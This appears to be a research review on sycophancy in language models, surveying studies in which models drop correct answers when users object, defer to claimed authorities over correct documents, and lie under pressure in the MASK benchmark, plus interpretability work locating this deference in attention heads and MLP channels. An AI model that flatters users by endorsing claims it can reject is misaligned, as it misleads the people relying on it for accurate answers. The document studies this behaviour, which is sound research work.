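Confidence was measured using the probabilities that the models assigned to each option, where the provider made them available. Under pressure, GPT-4's probability for the correct answer fell by an average of 0.51, and its probability for the expert's answer rose by an average of 0.69. It was more confident in its wrong answers under pressure (94.8%) than in its correct answers without pressure (86.9%). GPT-4.1's probabilities for the same two answers changed by an average of only 0.01 and 0.02.

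A high probability for a false reply still doesn't prove that the model has come to believe it. The probability measures how likely the model is to write that reply in that conversation, and a model that has learned to agree might be very likely to write something it would contradict elsewhere. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) therefore measures belief separately, by collecting a model's statement under pressure to lie and then three answers about the same proposition without pressure. If these answers are consistent, the benchmark treats them as the model's belief and compares the pressured statement with it. If they are inconsistent, it records that the model has no belief about the proposition.

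MASK separates honesty from accuracy. It defines a model as lying when it contradicts its own consistent answer, so a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest. MASK's prompts mostly give a model a reason to deceive someone, so its results don't measure how often models defer to mistaken users, but the same procedure would work for deference. If an assistant told a customer "60 days" and then answered "30 days" in three fresh conversations, the customer probably hadn't persuaded it of anything lasting.

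Some of MASK's scenarios supply the relevant facts in the prompt. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that these scenarios don't need questions about what the model believes, because it already has the facts. It would still be worth asking the shop's assistant a plain question about the returns period, to check that it had read the page correctly.

### What one correct answer proves

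A correct multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of knowledge because a model can guess. On a four-option question, the simplest correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks at random:

accuracy = K + (1 − K) / 4

Here K is the share of questions the model knows. Llama's accuracy of about 50% on GlobalMMLU implies a K of about 34%, so a third of its correct answers would be guesses. If it dropped those guesses as readily as its wrong answers, its flip rate on answers it knew would be about 54% instead of 64%. For GPT-5.4 mini, the same correction lowers the rate from 23% to 19%. Pure guessing therefore explains only a small part of the flips from right answers, though the models may have been unsure of many of their other correct answers.

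Models can also do better than random guessing on multiple-choice questions without knowing the fact. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model to choose the correct option without seeing the question, and it reached high accuracy on popular datasets. *BenchMarker* (2026) cautions that such success doesn't always come from superficial cues, since a model may work out the missing question from the options and then answer it.

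A model can also choose the wrong option despite knowing the answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) points out that scores based on an option's probability also depend on how familiar its wording is. The paper proposes writing several versions of each option and using the most probable one. An awkwardly worded true answer would also have a small truth margin, even in a model that knew the fact.

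Free-form answers offer better evidence. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats one correct answer to any of several paraphrases as strong evidence that a model has the relevant knowledge, because it is very unlikely to guess the right answer from thousands of candidates. This argument doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. One correct answer also shows only that the model has the fact somewhere, and a model that produces it once in 20 attempts can hardly rely on it when someone objects.

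### Asking again without the objection

Even with well-chosen questions, a changed answer doesn't show that the objection caused the change. Imagine a model that answers every question correctly 80% of the time and ignores its earlier replies. If it were asked each question twice with no objection, it would change about 20% of its right answers and at least 80% of its wrong ones. GPT-5.4 mini's rates in the SC-matrix are similar. GPT-5.4 mini isn't quite like the imaginary model, because fewer than half of its changes from wrong answers reached the right one. But comparing two answers still can't show how many of its flips would have happened without the objection.

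Huang and Zhang get that figure from copies of each conversation that leave out the objection. The correction can be large, because Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on the deeper arithmetic problems even without an objection.

The first answer may also be unusual for that model. In their moral dilemmas, Huang and Zhang sometimes inserted a verdict that the model had given in only a minority of its attempts. An opposing opinion then raised the rate of changes back to the usual verdict by 32.5 to 76.8 percentage points in nine of ten models, and the wording of the user's message made little difference. They interpret this mostly as a return to the model's normal answer, not as deference. A correct answer reached by luck could disappear in the same way.

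Liu and colleagues' results give another reason to use a control. With reasoning off, DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 4.1 points when the user stated the wrong answer and by 3.4 points when the user stated the right one. Agreement with the user can't explain the second drop. Without reasoning, all three models also became more accurate when the user wrongly said "yes", by 4.5 to 9.9 points, and less accurate when the user wrongly said "no". Both results would follow if any stated opinion made the models more inclined to answer "no". Huang and Zhang found a similar shift towards "no" under pressure when they asked for yes-or-no answers.

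Small changes to the prompt's format can also affect how often a model gives in. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction about how to format the reply from the objection to the original question, one small model gave in 19 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often on the same 36 questions. A control has to keep such instructions in the same place, or it replaces one difference with another.

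Both the pressured conversation and its control need repeated runs. Gupta and colleagues note that if a model gives in on 20% of attempts, a test that records only its most likely reply will detect no sycophancy. But Huang and Zhang calculate that even after a model gives the same verdict 21 times in a row, the chance of a different verdict on the next attempt could be as high as 13%.

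## Testing whether correct evidence in the prompt holds the answer in place

Olson's claim is about assistants that have the right document in the prompt, so quiz questions can't settle it. A document also makes it easier to establish what information a model had before the pressure began. A correct answer to a quiz question may be a guess, but if the shop's assistant answers "30 days" whenever it has the policy page and gives other figures whenever it doesn't, the answer must come from the page. An experimenter can then have the customer dispute the figure while the page stays in the prompt.

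### Documents against training

A document in the prompt may conflict with what the model learned in training, even before a user objects to it. *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers' view of this conflict changed. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models relied on parametric knowledge and sometimes gave answers that were not in the passage they were given. Chen and colleagues challenged this in 2022, finding that models followed the text much more when given several reliable passages instead of one.

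More recent results suggest that models readily follow both helpful and misleading documents. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026) tested six models on health questions. Helpful documents raised their accuracy close to the maximum, while adversarial ones could lower it close to zero. So when a correct document fails to protect an answer, the reason is probably not that the model ignores documents in general. But a model that adopts the stance of whatever it reads will also be easily swayed by the next piece of text, which in a chat usually comes from the user.

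### Rating confidence in 770 climate claims

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, tested what happens when a user disputes the US National Climate Assessments. Experts from several agencies produce these reports, which Congress requires. They rate their confidence in each key finding as very high, high, medium or low, and explain why. The team split the findings of the fourth and fifth assessments into 770 single claims and asked models to choose the confidence level for each.

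This question leaves more room for judgement than how long a shop allows for returns. A model could accept that a claim is true and still change its answer from "high" to "medium" under pressure from a user.

The prompts had four levels of evidence. The first gave only the claim, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. The second added a summary of the supporting studies and data, the third added a section on uncertainties and research gaps, and the fourth added the experts' account of their confidence. Prompts at the fourth level included about 5,000 characters from the assessment on average.

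At each level, the researchers compared a neutral prompt with three kinds of pressure. In the direct version, the user claimed to know the research area and called the evidence weak. In the sceptical version, the user complained that the rating seemed too high and asked whether the model was sure it wasn't overestimating. In the authority appeal, the user reported hearing from "multiple researchers" that the evidence base was quite limited. The user always backed the level farthest from the correct one, so for a claim that the experts rated high or very high, the user said "low".

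The researchers read off the probability that each model gave to the letters A to D as its next piece of text, without having it write a reply. They then rescaled the four probabilities to add up to one. If a model gave the letters 0.10, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, they would become 20%, 60%, 16% and 4%, and B would count as its answer. This method avoids having to grade badly formatted replies, and it can reveal a shift towards the user even when the top answer stays the same.

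The team tested 19 open models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. This table shows how often four of them chose the right level under the authority appeal.

| Model | Claim only | With supporting evidence | With research gaps added | With the experts' confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
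| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

With only the claim and no pressure, Mistral chose the right level 52.9% of the time, so it must have abandoned at least nine in ten of its correct answers when the user mentioned the researchers. Qwen fell almost as far, from 50.5%. Llama's neutral score was only 31.8%, so mentioning the researchers barely changed its accuracy, but the sceptical challenge cut it to 14.7%.

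These falls are less informative than they look. The experts rated 53.9% of the claims "high", so a model that always answered "high" would have beaten all three neutral scores. The models may not have really known the right levels, in which case the user displaced only a default answer.

The size of the shift is still hard to justify. The assessments contain 415 claims rated high and only 13 rated low. To make "low" the better answer for a claim that would otherwise probably be "high", the user's report would have to be about 32 times as likely when the right level was low as when it was high. A stranger's account of what unnamed researchers think is far less reliable than that. But a model could only apply this reasoning if it had learned how rarely low-confidence findings appear in such assessments.

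The two right-hand columns are more useful for separating a knowledge gap from a behaviour gap because their prompts contain much more relevant information. Evidence clearly helped Mistral and Qwen. For Llama and Gemma, adding the supporting evidence and then the gaps lowered accuracy, which recovered only when the prompt included the experts' own statement of confidence. Even then, both did worse under pressure than a model would have done by ignoring the prompt and always answering "high".

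Mistral's 58.6% is higher than its neutral score without evidence, but testing whether the document cancelled out the pressure requires a comparison with a neutral prompt containing the same document. Koneru and colleagues report that accuracy under neutral prompts usually rose as they added evidence, and that models still shifted towards the user when they had the full text. So a document can greatly raise accuracy without fully protecting the answer.

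### Why research gaps might help the user's case

Koneru's team suspects that a statement of uncertainty gives a model more room to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. This is plausible because the instructions for the experiment's confidence scale described low confidence in terms of limited sources, extrapolation and inconsistent findings, all of which a section on research gaps is likely to mention.

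In an invented example, experts have high confidence that heavy rainfall is increasing in a region, although some local records are short. If the document mentions the short records but not the experts' rating, the model can't infer how much the records mattered to the experts. If the user then says that researchers consider the evidence limited, the document appears to support this, and moving from "high" to "medium" might be warranted. Moving to "low" would be much harder to defend. Neither change is reasonable if the document also includes the experts' high rating and shows that they had considered the short records.

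On this explanation, part of the problem is missing information, because the model has the uncertainties but not the judgement that puts them in proportion. That is closer to a knowledge gap than to a habit of deferring. If so, gaps in the evidence should lower the ratings even when no user is present, but the team found that more context usually improved neutral accuracy. The stated gaps seem to matter less on their own than when a user exploits them.

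The gaps also can't explain everything in the table. Gemma lost 10.3 percentage points when the researchers added the supporting evidence without mentioning any gaps, even though a summary of supporting studies ought to make a claim look stronger. It lost another 4.9 when they added the gaps. Perhaps the user's remark about "the evidence base here" carries more weight when the prompt contains an evidence base, but the experiment didn't test this. The smaller changes deserve some caution because the paper gives point estimates from one run per condition, and claims from the same finding share much of their text, so they aren't fully independent.

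Accuracy doesn't distinguish between a small slip and a complete surrender. For a claim rated "high", it treats "medium" and "low" as equally wrong. The researchers therefore also calculated a ranked probability score:

score = (P1 − T1)² + (P2 − T2)² + (P3 − T3)²

P1 is the probability of "very high", P2 the combined probability of the top two levels, and P3 that of the top three. Each T is 1 if its group includes the right level and 0 if it doesn't. If the right level is "high", a model certain of "high" scores 0, one certain of "medium" scores 1, and one certain of "low" scores 2. Gemma's score under the authority appeal got worse when the researchers added the evidence, and worse again when they added the gaps, so its errors were also moving farther from the experts' rating.

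A model's apparent certainty was of little use in predicting these errors. The team measured how widely each model spread its probability over the four levels. For Gemma 3 4B, this variance stayed between 0.073 and 0.092, about what a 90 to 10 split between two neighbouring levels would produce. With only the claim in the prompt, the same model got every answer wrong under the authority appeal. Phi-4, a 15-billion-parameter model with a variance of nearly 0.6, still got 44.3% right. Someone who used certainty to decide which answers to check would have trusted Gemma over the more accurate Phi-4.

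### Other explanations for the ratings

The fullest level of evidence nearly states the answer, because the experts' statement usually contains one of the four confidence terms. This makes it a fairly good test of whether a model will keep an answer it only has to read, as the shop's assistant does, but a poor test of whether the model can weigh climate science. Some findings contained several claims with different ratings, so a model may still have had to work out which term belonged to which claim. If it misread them, the same kind of error should also appear under neutral prompts.

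A bigger difficulty is that all three pressure messages end with "Please rate it accordingly." A model trained to follow instructions might treat this as an order to enter the user's rating, regardless of how it judges the evidence. *Pander Score* found a similar effect, in which models moved further towards a user's belief when the user gave them a task that assumed it. Obeying the instruction would still be a failure in an assistant that people rely on for accurate ratings, but the failure would be in telling an instruction from a claim and would have little to do with giving the user's word too much weight as evidence. Repeating the experiment without that sentence would show how much of the effect depends on it.

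Apparent resistance can mislead as well. Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in the study, scored 54.2% both with and without the authority appeal when it had only the claim. It got 417 answers right, and answering "high" every time would have got 415. The model probably gave the same answer to almost every question, in which case its score held steady because neither the claim nor the user affected its answers. This also weakens the paper's finding that resistance doesn't improve steadily with size. In the Gemma family, the 1- and 4-billion-parameter models scored zero under the same conditions and the 12-billion one scored 26.9%, so without the smallest model these scores never fall as size increases.

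The single-message format may have made the pressure weaker than in a real chat, because the sceptical user complained about a rating that the model hadn't yet given. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a user's counterargument more often when it arrives as a follow-up than when they judge both arguments together. Yao and colleagues also found much larger effects when a user named a wrong option after the model had answered. But the format was also demanding, because the models had to choose a letter without working through the evidence.

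A written answer would show where the reasoning went wrong. Dang, Mazza and Pendgaonkar (2026), in *SICD*, designed a test for this using ten invented medical emergencies. In each case, the evidence supports one diagnosis and the user pushes for another that has no support. Their method tracks which diagnosis the model's reasoning supports, because reasoning can be fluent and consistent even when it starts from the user's false premise. Applied to the climate claims, the method could distinguish a model that misjudges the research gaps from one that judges them correctly but still enters the user's rating.

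Koneru's team put the correct text in every prompt that was meant to contain evidence. A deployed assistant has to find that text itself and may retrieve something irrelevant or out of date. The documents in the experiment were therefore more likely to help a model keep its correct answer than they would be in most products, yet many models still gave in to user pressure.

### The user's passage and the database's passage

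Li's team looked at a different kind of dispute, in which the user contradicts a retrieved document by supplying another document. They took Wikipedia passages paired with questions, copied each passage, and replaced the correct answer in the copy with a false one. They also had a language model reword one of the two versions so that they differed in more than the answer. One version went into the prompt as the database's search result and the other as part of the user's message. The researchers could then swap the two to see whether a falsehood misled the model more when it came from the user.

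It did in all six models they tested. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers, first with the database's passage at the start of the prompt and then with the user's passage there.

| Model | Database first: user wrong | Database first: database wrong | User first: user wrong | User first: database wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 11.6% | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma | 24.6% | 10.5% | 24.3% | 11.4% |
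| Llama 2 7B | 24.1% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.1% | 7.2% | 14.7% | 9.7% |
| Mistral | 19.8% | 2.5% | 15.5% | 4.1% |
| Vicuna | 32.8% | 9.7% | 20.1% | 18.6% |

Li and colleagues call this authority bias. The bias exists whichever passage comes first, but it is larger when the user's passage comes last. In that order, a falsehood from the user caused on average 14.3 percentage points more errors than one from the database. With the user's passage first, the difference was 8.1 points, and in Vicuna it almost disappeared. Some of what looks like trust in the user is therefore probably a preference for the most recent text, although Li and colleagues conclude that the order of the passages isn't an important factor.

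The user's passage had another advantage because the user introduced it by asking the model to read "the following paragraphs" and answer a question, while the database's passage came with only a label. A model that followed the user's request closely would pay extra attention to those paragraphs. As in the climate experiment, this mixes the effect of instructions with the effect of who is speaking.

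These results are also somewhat encouraging, because the models answered correctly in about two thirds to nearly nine tenths of cases even when the user supplied a whole passage supporting the wrong answer. But the questions came from Wikipedia, which was almost certainly in the models' training data, so parametric knowledge may often have led them to favour the correct passage. The researchers accept that this could influence the results and rely on the comparison between user and database to limit the problem. The comparison does show a bias, but it can't show how well a correct document would work when the model has no prior knowledge of its contents, as with the shop's assistant and the returns policy.

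Models also made more errors on numbers than on places or organisations, apparently because a false number fits more easily into the surrounding text. A returns policy still reads naturally if someone changes 30 days to 60, but a passage about deserts and pyramids reads oddly if Egypt becomes New York.

Models were also more easily misled by a false passage that continued the story of the true one. In one example, the true passage describes Beyoncé as the lead singer of Destiny's Child, and the false one describes her later reviving an earlier group, Girl's Tyme. Read as successive events, the two passages don't contradict each other. The shop's assistant would have a similar problem if a customer invented a recent policy change, since the later policy is normally the right one to follow.

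### Trust in people, or trouble judging passages

Li's team distinguishes authority bias from sycophancy because the user in their experiment only wants an accurate answer and expresses no preference. They think the model gives the user's claim too much weight because the user is human. This is close to the view that models misjudge how strong a claim is as evidence, and it has some outside support. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), in which no user vouches for the documents, reports that models cite a document more readily when a label says that a human wrote it, even if a language model did.

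Yet models don't consistently favour human sources. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but when choosing whose predictions to rely on, they tended to pick the algorithm, even where the experts had performed better. Smaller models were more prone to this inconsistency. If stated trust is such a poor guide to which source a model uses, a passage's human origin may not explain its extra influence.

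A simpler possibility is that the models couldn't tell which passage to believe. Li's team asked five of them to pick the more credible passage, where guessing would be right half the time. When the prompt said which passage came from the user and which from the database, the models chose the true one between 48.7% and 59.0% of the time. Four of the five did about as badly without that information. Mistral chose correctly 73.8% of the time without the source labels but only 57.5% with them, so the labels may have led it to rely less on the content.

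Given only the correct passage, the same five models answered between 87.8% and 93.9% of the questions correctly. Their error rates were about the same when the database was wrong and the user was right, which suggests that a false database passage did hardly any harm. A false passage from the user clearly did harm. So these models could usually extract the right answer from the prompt, but they lacked a reliable way to choose between two sources. More text on the topic wouldn't have given them one, but information about where each passage came from might have, if they had known how to use it.

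### Do newer models side with the document?

The models in these two studies are small or old by late-2026 standards, and results on newer ones look more encouraging. Shapira and colleagues found that when a credible source and a user backed different wrong answers, current models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. Such models might also follow a correct policy page over a customer.

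But in the test by Shapira and colleagues, a credible source such as a professor opposes the user, whereas in Koneru's authority appeal the credible source supports the user. A model that habitually follows whoever sounds most expert could side with the professor in the first case and with the "multiple researchers" in the second, although the researchers exist only in the user's message. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models defer more when the person endorsing an answer has a higher stated rank, with "Chief Medical Officer" and "senior judge" among the most effective titles. An assistant may be more likely to give in to a customer who says that the head of returns approved 60 days than to one who is merely sure of it.

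This doesn't explain all of Koneru's results, because many of the stronger models were also vulnerable to the direct version, in which the user claimed to know the field but cited nobody. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues that deferring to sources and agreeing with users are not interchangeable, so it would be risky to predict one from the other. The limited overlap between the two sets of weights in Shapira's pruning experiment is compatible with that view.

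A claim's position in the prompt may matter more than whether it comes from a system note or the user. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) points out that studies comparing the two usually change the position as well, since the system note comes before the question and the user's message comes after it. To test position separately, the researchers moved the same paragraph around in prompts for Qwen3.5-27B, using questions that the model answers correctly on its own. They found that position had the larger effect. In an ordinary chat, a document that the assistant fetched early on is therefore at a disadvantage against a user who objects later, even if the model trusts both equally. Shapira's team varied the order of the source and the user, so position alone can't explain its result, but position may have contributed to Koneru's.

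How much reasoning the document requires probably matters as well. The current models that Yang and colleagues tested gave way far more often when refuting the user took many clues than when it took one. Similarly, in the climate experiment, four models did poorly when they had to infer the experts' rating from studies and uncertainties, but recovered sharply when one statement in the prompt gave the rating. If current models follow the same pattern, a page that states "30 days" should protect the answer well against a customer who merely insists. A policy with separate rules for sale items, opened packaging and orders from abroad would protect it less, even though it contains everything the assistant needs.

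## Whether the correct answer is still represented inside the model when it agrees

When the shop's assistant agrees to 60 days, its reply doesn't show whether the "30 days" it read still affected its answer. Researchers can check this in open models, where they can see the numbers a model computes before it answers. If they can still use those numbers to tell the user's false claim from a true one while the model endorses the false claim, missing information can't explain the failure.

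### Reading a signal and silencing a component

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. The model has a stack of layers, each of which adds to these lists. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "it" can include information from the noun it refers to. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's list separately. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads in total. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

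The numbers that a model computes for a particular prompt are its activations. They change with every prompt, whereas the weights stay fixed after training. To find a signal for falsehood, researchers can collect activations for many false and many true statements and subtract the averages:

direction = average activation for false statements − average activation for true statements

A new activation that lies far along this direction resembles those of the false statements. A probe is a small classifier that learns a similar distinction from examples. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's output, which gives a rough idea of the answer the model would produce if it stopped there.

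Finding a signal doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe could probably detect whether a question was in capital letters, even if that made no difference to the answer. To test for use, researchers can silence a head by setting its output to zero, or patch it by inserting the output it produced for another prompt. If the reply changes, the head had some influence on it.

### The heads that sycophancy and lying share

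*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) examines whether a sycophantic model misses the user's error or notices it and agrees anyway. The study tests twelve open models from five labs, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user gives a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In another, the model judges whether a statement about a different trivia question is true or false.

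For each attention head, Pandey measured how much the output differed between the right and wrong versions of a prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the 15 heads with the largest differences on the true-or-false task were also in the top 15 on the other task. Chance would produce about one match. Across the twelve models, 40 to 87% of the top heads matched. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, Gemma's overlap fell to 5 of 15. In seven models, many of the same heads also ranked highly when Pandey instructed the model to lie.

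Pandey then silenced Gemma's 13 shared heads. Gemma's rate of agreement with wrong claims rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on the neutral true-or-false statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads had apparently been limiting its agreement with false claims. A general tendency to say yes doesn't easily explain the increase, since calling every statement true would have cut accuracy to about 50%. Pandey concludes that sycophancy is "a routing failure rather than a knowledge gap".

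The Gemma result does not fully support that conclusion. Before the intervention, Gemma misjudged 31% of the statements and agreed with 28% of the wrong claims, so lack of knowledge could account for most of its ordinary agreement. The jump to 81% shows that Gemma can be made to endorse claims it is able to reject, but only with some of its heads disabled. Gemma also judged statements just as well without those heads, which is odd if they detect errors. It may store the same information elsewhere, or it may never have used these heads to judge statements.

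The same intervention had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B. This model had agreed with every wrong claim, and silencing its shared heads cut that rate by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on the true-or-false test was 50% both before and after, the level of guessing, so that test can't show that its knowledge survived. Even in Gemma, the shared heads don't only reduce agreement with wrong claims. When Pandey silenced all the heads and restored only two of the shared ones, Gemma agreed with wrong claims 58% of the time, compared with 32% for the intact model on the same prompts.

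Results on large models depend on the type of intervention. Replacing the output of the shared heads with their average had no clear effect on Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because large models have backup routes for the same information. Removing the whole direction from the model's activations did have an effect:

new activation = old activation − the part that lies along the direction

This raised agreement with wrong claims by 10.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B and by 27 points in Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer training in conversation. The newer model was much less sycophantic to begin with (3.5% compared with 39%), but 51 of its top 72 heads were still shared, compared with 57 in the older model.

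The strongest support for a behaviour gap comes from a small training experiment. Pandey used DPO to teach Mistral 7B and Gemma-2-2B to correct users who were wrong and agree with those who were right. On new questions, agreement with wrong claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. The training had covered different trivia, so it can't have supplied the missing answers. A probe trained on the "Am I correct?" prompts also separated true from false statements about as well after DPO as before.

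### Weakening one matrix

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification*, traces deference to an even smaller part of the model. An MLP transforms activations by multiplying them by weight matrices, which are large grids of numbers. A method called singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels. Each channel measures how closely the activation matches one pattern and adds a corresponding amount of another:

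matrix output = sum over channels of (strength × match with input pattern × output pattern)

Noël found that the strongest channels of a single MLP matrix controlled much of the sycophancy in ten of eleven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Weakening these channels lowered the sycophancy rate by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts. The exception was Mistral 7B, where Noël had predicted from the spread of channel strengths that the edit would fail.

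Weakening a channel adds no facts to a model, so if the edited model then gives the correct answer, that answer must already have been in its weights. This is evidence against what Calderon and colleagues would call an empty shelf, where the answer is missing from the weights. It doesn't show that the model was computing the correct answer while it agreed with the user, because the edit may have let the model retrieve an answer that it would otherwise not have retrieved.

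Noël's choice of component is also hard to reconcile with some other results. Pandey's evidence concerns attention heads. Kumarappan and Mujoo, in *Not Just RLHF*, studied groups of models that influence one another and found that attention in layers 14 to 18 accounted for most of the effect and the MLPs for almost none. These findings may be compatible, since interventions at several points along the same pathway can change a reply, but they make it risky to treat any one component as the place where deference happens. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same pattern in base models, whereas Noël attributes the conflict between truthfulness and compliance to instruction tuning.

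The website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists Pandey's and Noël's papers without indicating whether they belong to the main programme or a workshop.

### Overridden, or never looked up

*When Truth Is Overridden*, by Wang and colleagues, appeared in the proceedings of AAAI 2026, another large AI conference. Its title suggests that a model reaches the right answer and then discards it. The measurements inside the model suggest something else. The team applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as they answered multiple-choice questions, and scored each option at every layer:

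score of an option = (its logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

In Llama's first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's wrong one had a clearly higher logit, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Without a user's opinion in the prompt, the right answer pulled ahead from around layer 16. With one, the user's answer became dominant by about layer 19, and the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer. The paper's abstract describes this as an override of learned knowledge. That is accurate if it means knowledge stored in the weights, but the logit lens does not show the model first settling on the correct answer and then giving it up.

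Wang's team also copied activations from the prompt without an opinion into the prompt with one. This reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap induced sycophancy. But they swapped activations at layer 32, the model's last, which comes close to replacing the answer itself, so the result provides little evidence about what happened in earlier layers.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, checked more carefully that the models could answer the questions. They started with science questions that three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly, and kept only those on which a model still chose the right answer when the researchers swapped the options' labels or texts. They then studied the cases where a user's stated opinion made the model switch answers. In Llama, the right answer rose sharply after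 layer 16 when the prompt contained no opinion, but when the prompt included the user's opinion, the user's answer rose instead.

Chen's team patched activations from the plain prompt into the prompt with the opinion, one layer at a time, to find where the opinion began to affect the answer. The patches began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. When the model's answer had changed only because the researchers swapped two labels, patching had no effect until layer 17. So the user's opinion reached the final token several layers before the model looked up an answer. A small group of early heads carried it there. A probe could easily read the user's wrong answer from these heads, but not the correct one. Later heads, which retrieved the correct answer for plain questions, retrieved the user's answer instead.

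Silencing a few early heads removed most of Llama's agreement with wrong opinions and hardly affected its accuracy on plain questions. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same when the questions had no lettered options, when the user named the answer after the model's reply, and when the user described an answer without using any of its words. The heads therefore did more than copy a letter or a word.

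On this evidence, a user's opinion can change what a model retrieves, so a model that agrees with an answer the user names may not have retrieved the correct one. This is still a behaviour gap, but it is a different kind of failure from retrieving the correct answer and suppressing it to agree with the user.

Doubt alone seems to work differently. When the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user named an answer. Several of the others encoded the correct answer and appeared to push the model away from it. This fits the suspicion of Yao and colleagues that sycophancy covers two behaviours. However, the correct answer in these conversations was always the one the model had just given, so the heads might encode whichever answer is under dispute. Repeating the test on conversations in which the model's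 first answer is wrong would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Pandey's and Chen's results may differ partly because their prompts set different tasks. With "Am I correct?", the model has to check a claim, while Chen's prompts require it to supply an answer. A model could recognise that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without recalling that Canberra is. Chen's team suggests that Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing right claims with wrong ones. If so, one model could contain both sets of heads, with some carrying the user's claim and others responding to whether it is true.

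### The sentence at which a model commits

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so researchers can also look for where the text shifts towards the user's answer. Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) did this with four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters in *Sycophantic Anchors*, an ACL student research workshop paper. They used school science questions that a model had answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without pressure. In the test conversations, users talked about their worries or personal circumstances before suggesting a wrong answer.

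The researchers cut off the reasoning before and after each sentence and had the model finish it 20 times from each point. They then calculated:

importance of a sentence = success rate from just before it − success rate from just after it

A sentence counts as a sycophantic anchor if it lowers the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village was destroyed by a tsunami suggests a wrong answer about what happens where tectonic plates meet. At first, the model gives the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, a higher probability than the user's answer. After the model mentions the village, the log ratio between the two probabilities falls from 5.4 to −2.4. In natural logarithms, that is a change from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 11 to 1 against it.

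This is a much clearer case of a model reaching a correct answer and abandoning it than anything in Wang's layer measurements. Both findings can hold because the model runs through all its layers again for each new sentence. It may retrieve the right answer while writing one sentence and the user's answer while writing a later one.

Duszenko's team tested how early the agreement becomes detectable by training probes on activations at the end of the prompt and at the end of the anchor sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

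| Model | Accuracy at end of prompt | Accuracy at anchor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 72.9% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

The team concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The Llama figures support this reasonably well. But in the smallest Qwen model, about two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing was present before the model wrote anything. A simple probe can also miss information encoded in a more complicated form, so a score near 50% wouldn't prove that the prompt had no effect.

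The researchers counted 1,462 anchors in 509 pieces of Llama's reasoning, nearly three per piece, although only 101 of those pieces ended in agreement with the user. A success rate can't fall by more than 100 points in total, so a piece can contain at most two anchors unless the rate recovers in between. Either the model often wavered between the two answers, or some of the labels reflect noise in the 20 completions. Both explanations weaken the idea that the model commits to an answer at a single moment.

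Duszenko's team hypothesizes that these sentences are detectable because the model has to suppress what it knows. In the Llama model, probes detected the anchors about 15% better than a classifier that used only the words, so the probes picked up something beyond the words themselves. In Falcon, the word-based classifier outperformed the probes by about 9%. The researchers think Falcon may store the signal in a component that their probes didn't read.

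### Reasoning and answer in commercial models

Outside researchers can't examine the activations of most commercial models, but they can compare the reasoning those models display with their answers. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about images, including clock faces, pathology slides and diagrams for maths problems. The study tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Small 4 and Grok 4.2 on questions that each model had answered correctly without pressure. The image stayed in the prompt throughout, so the user was contradicting evidence that the model still had in context.

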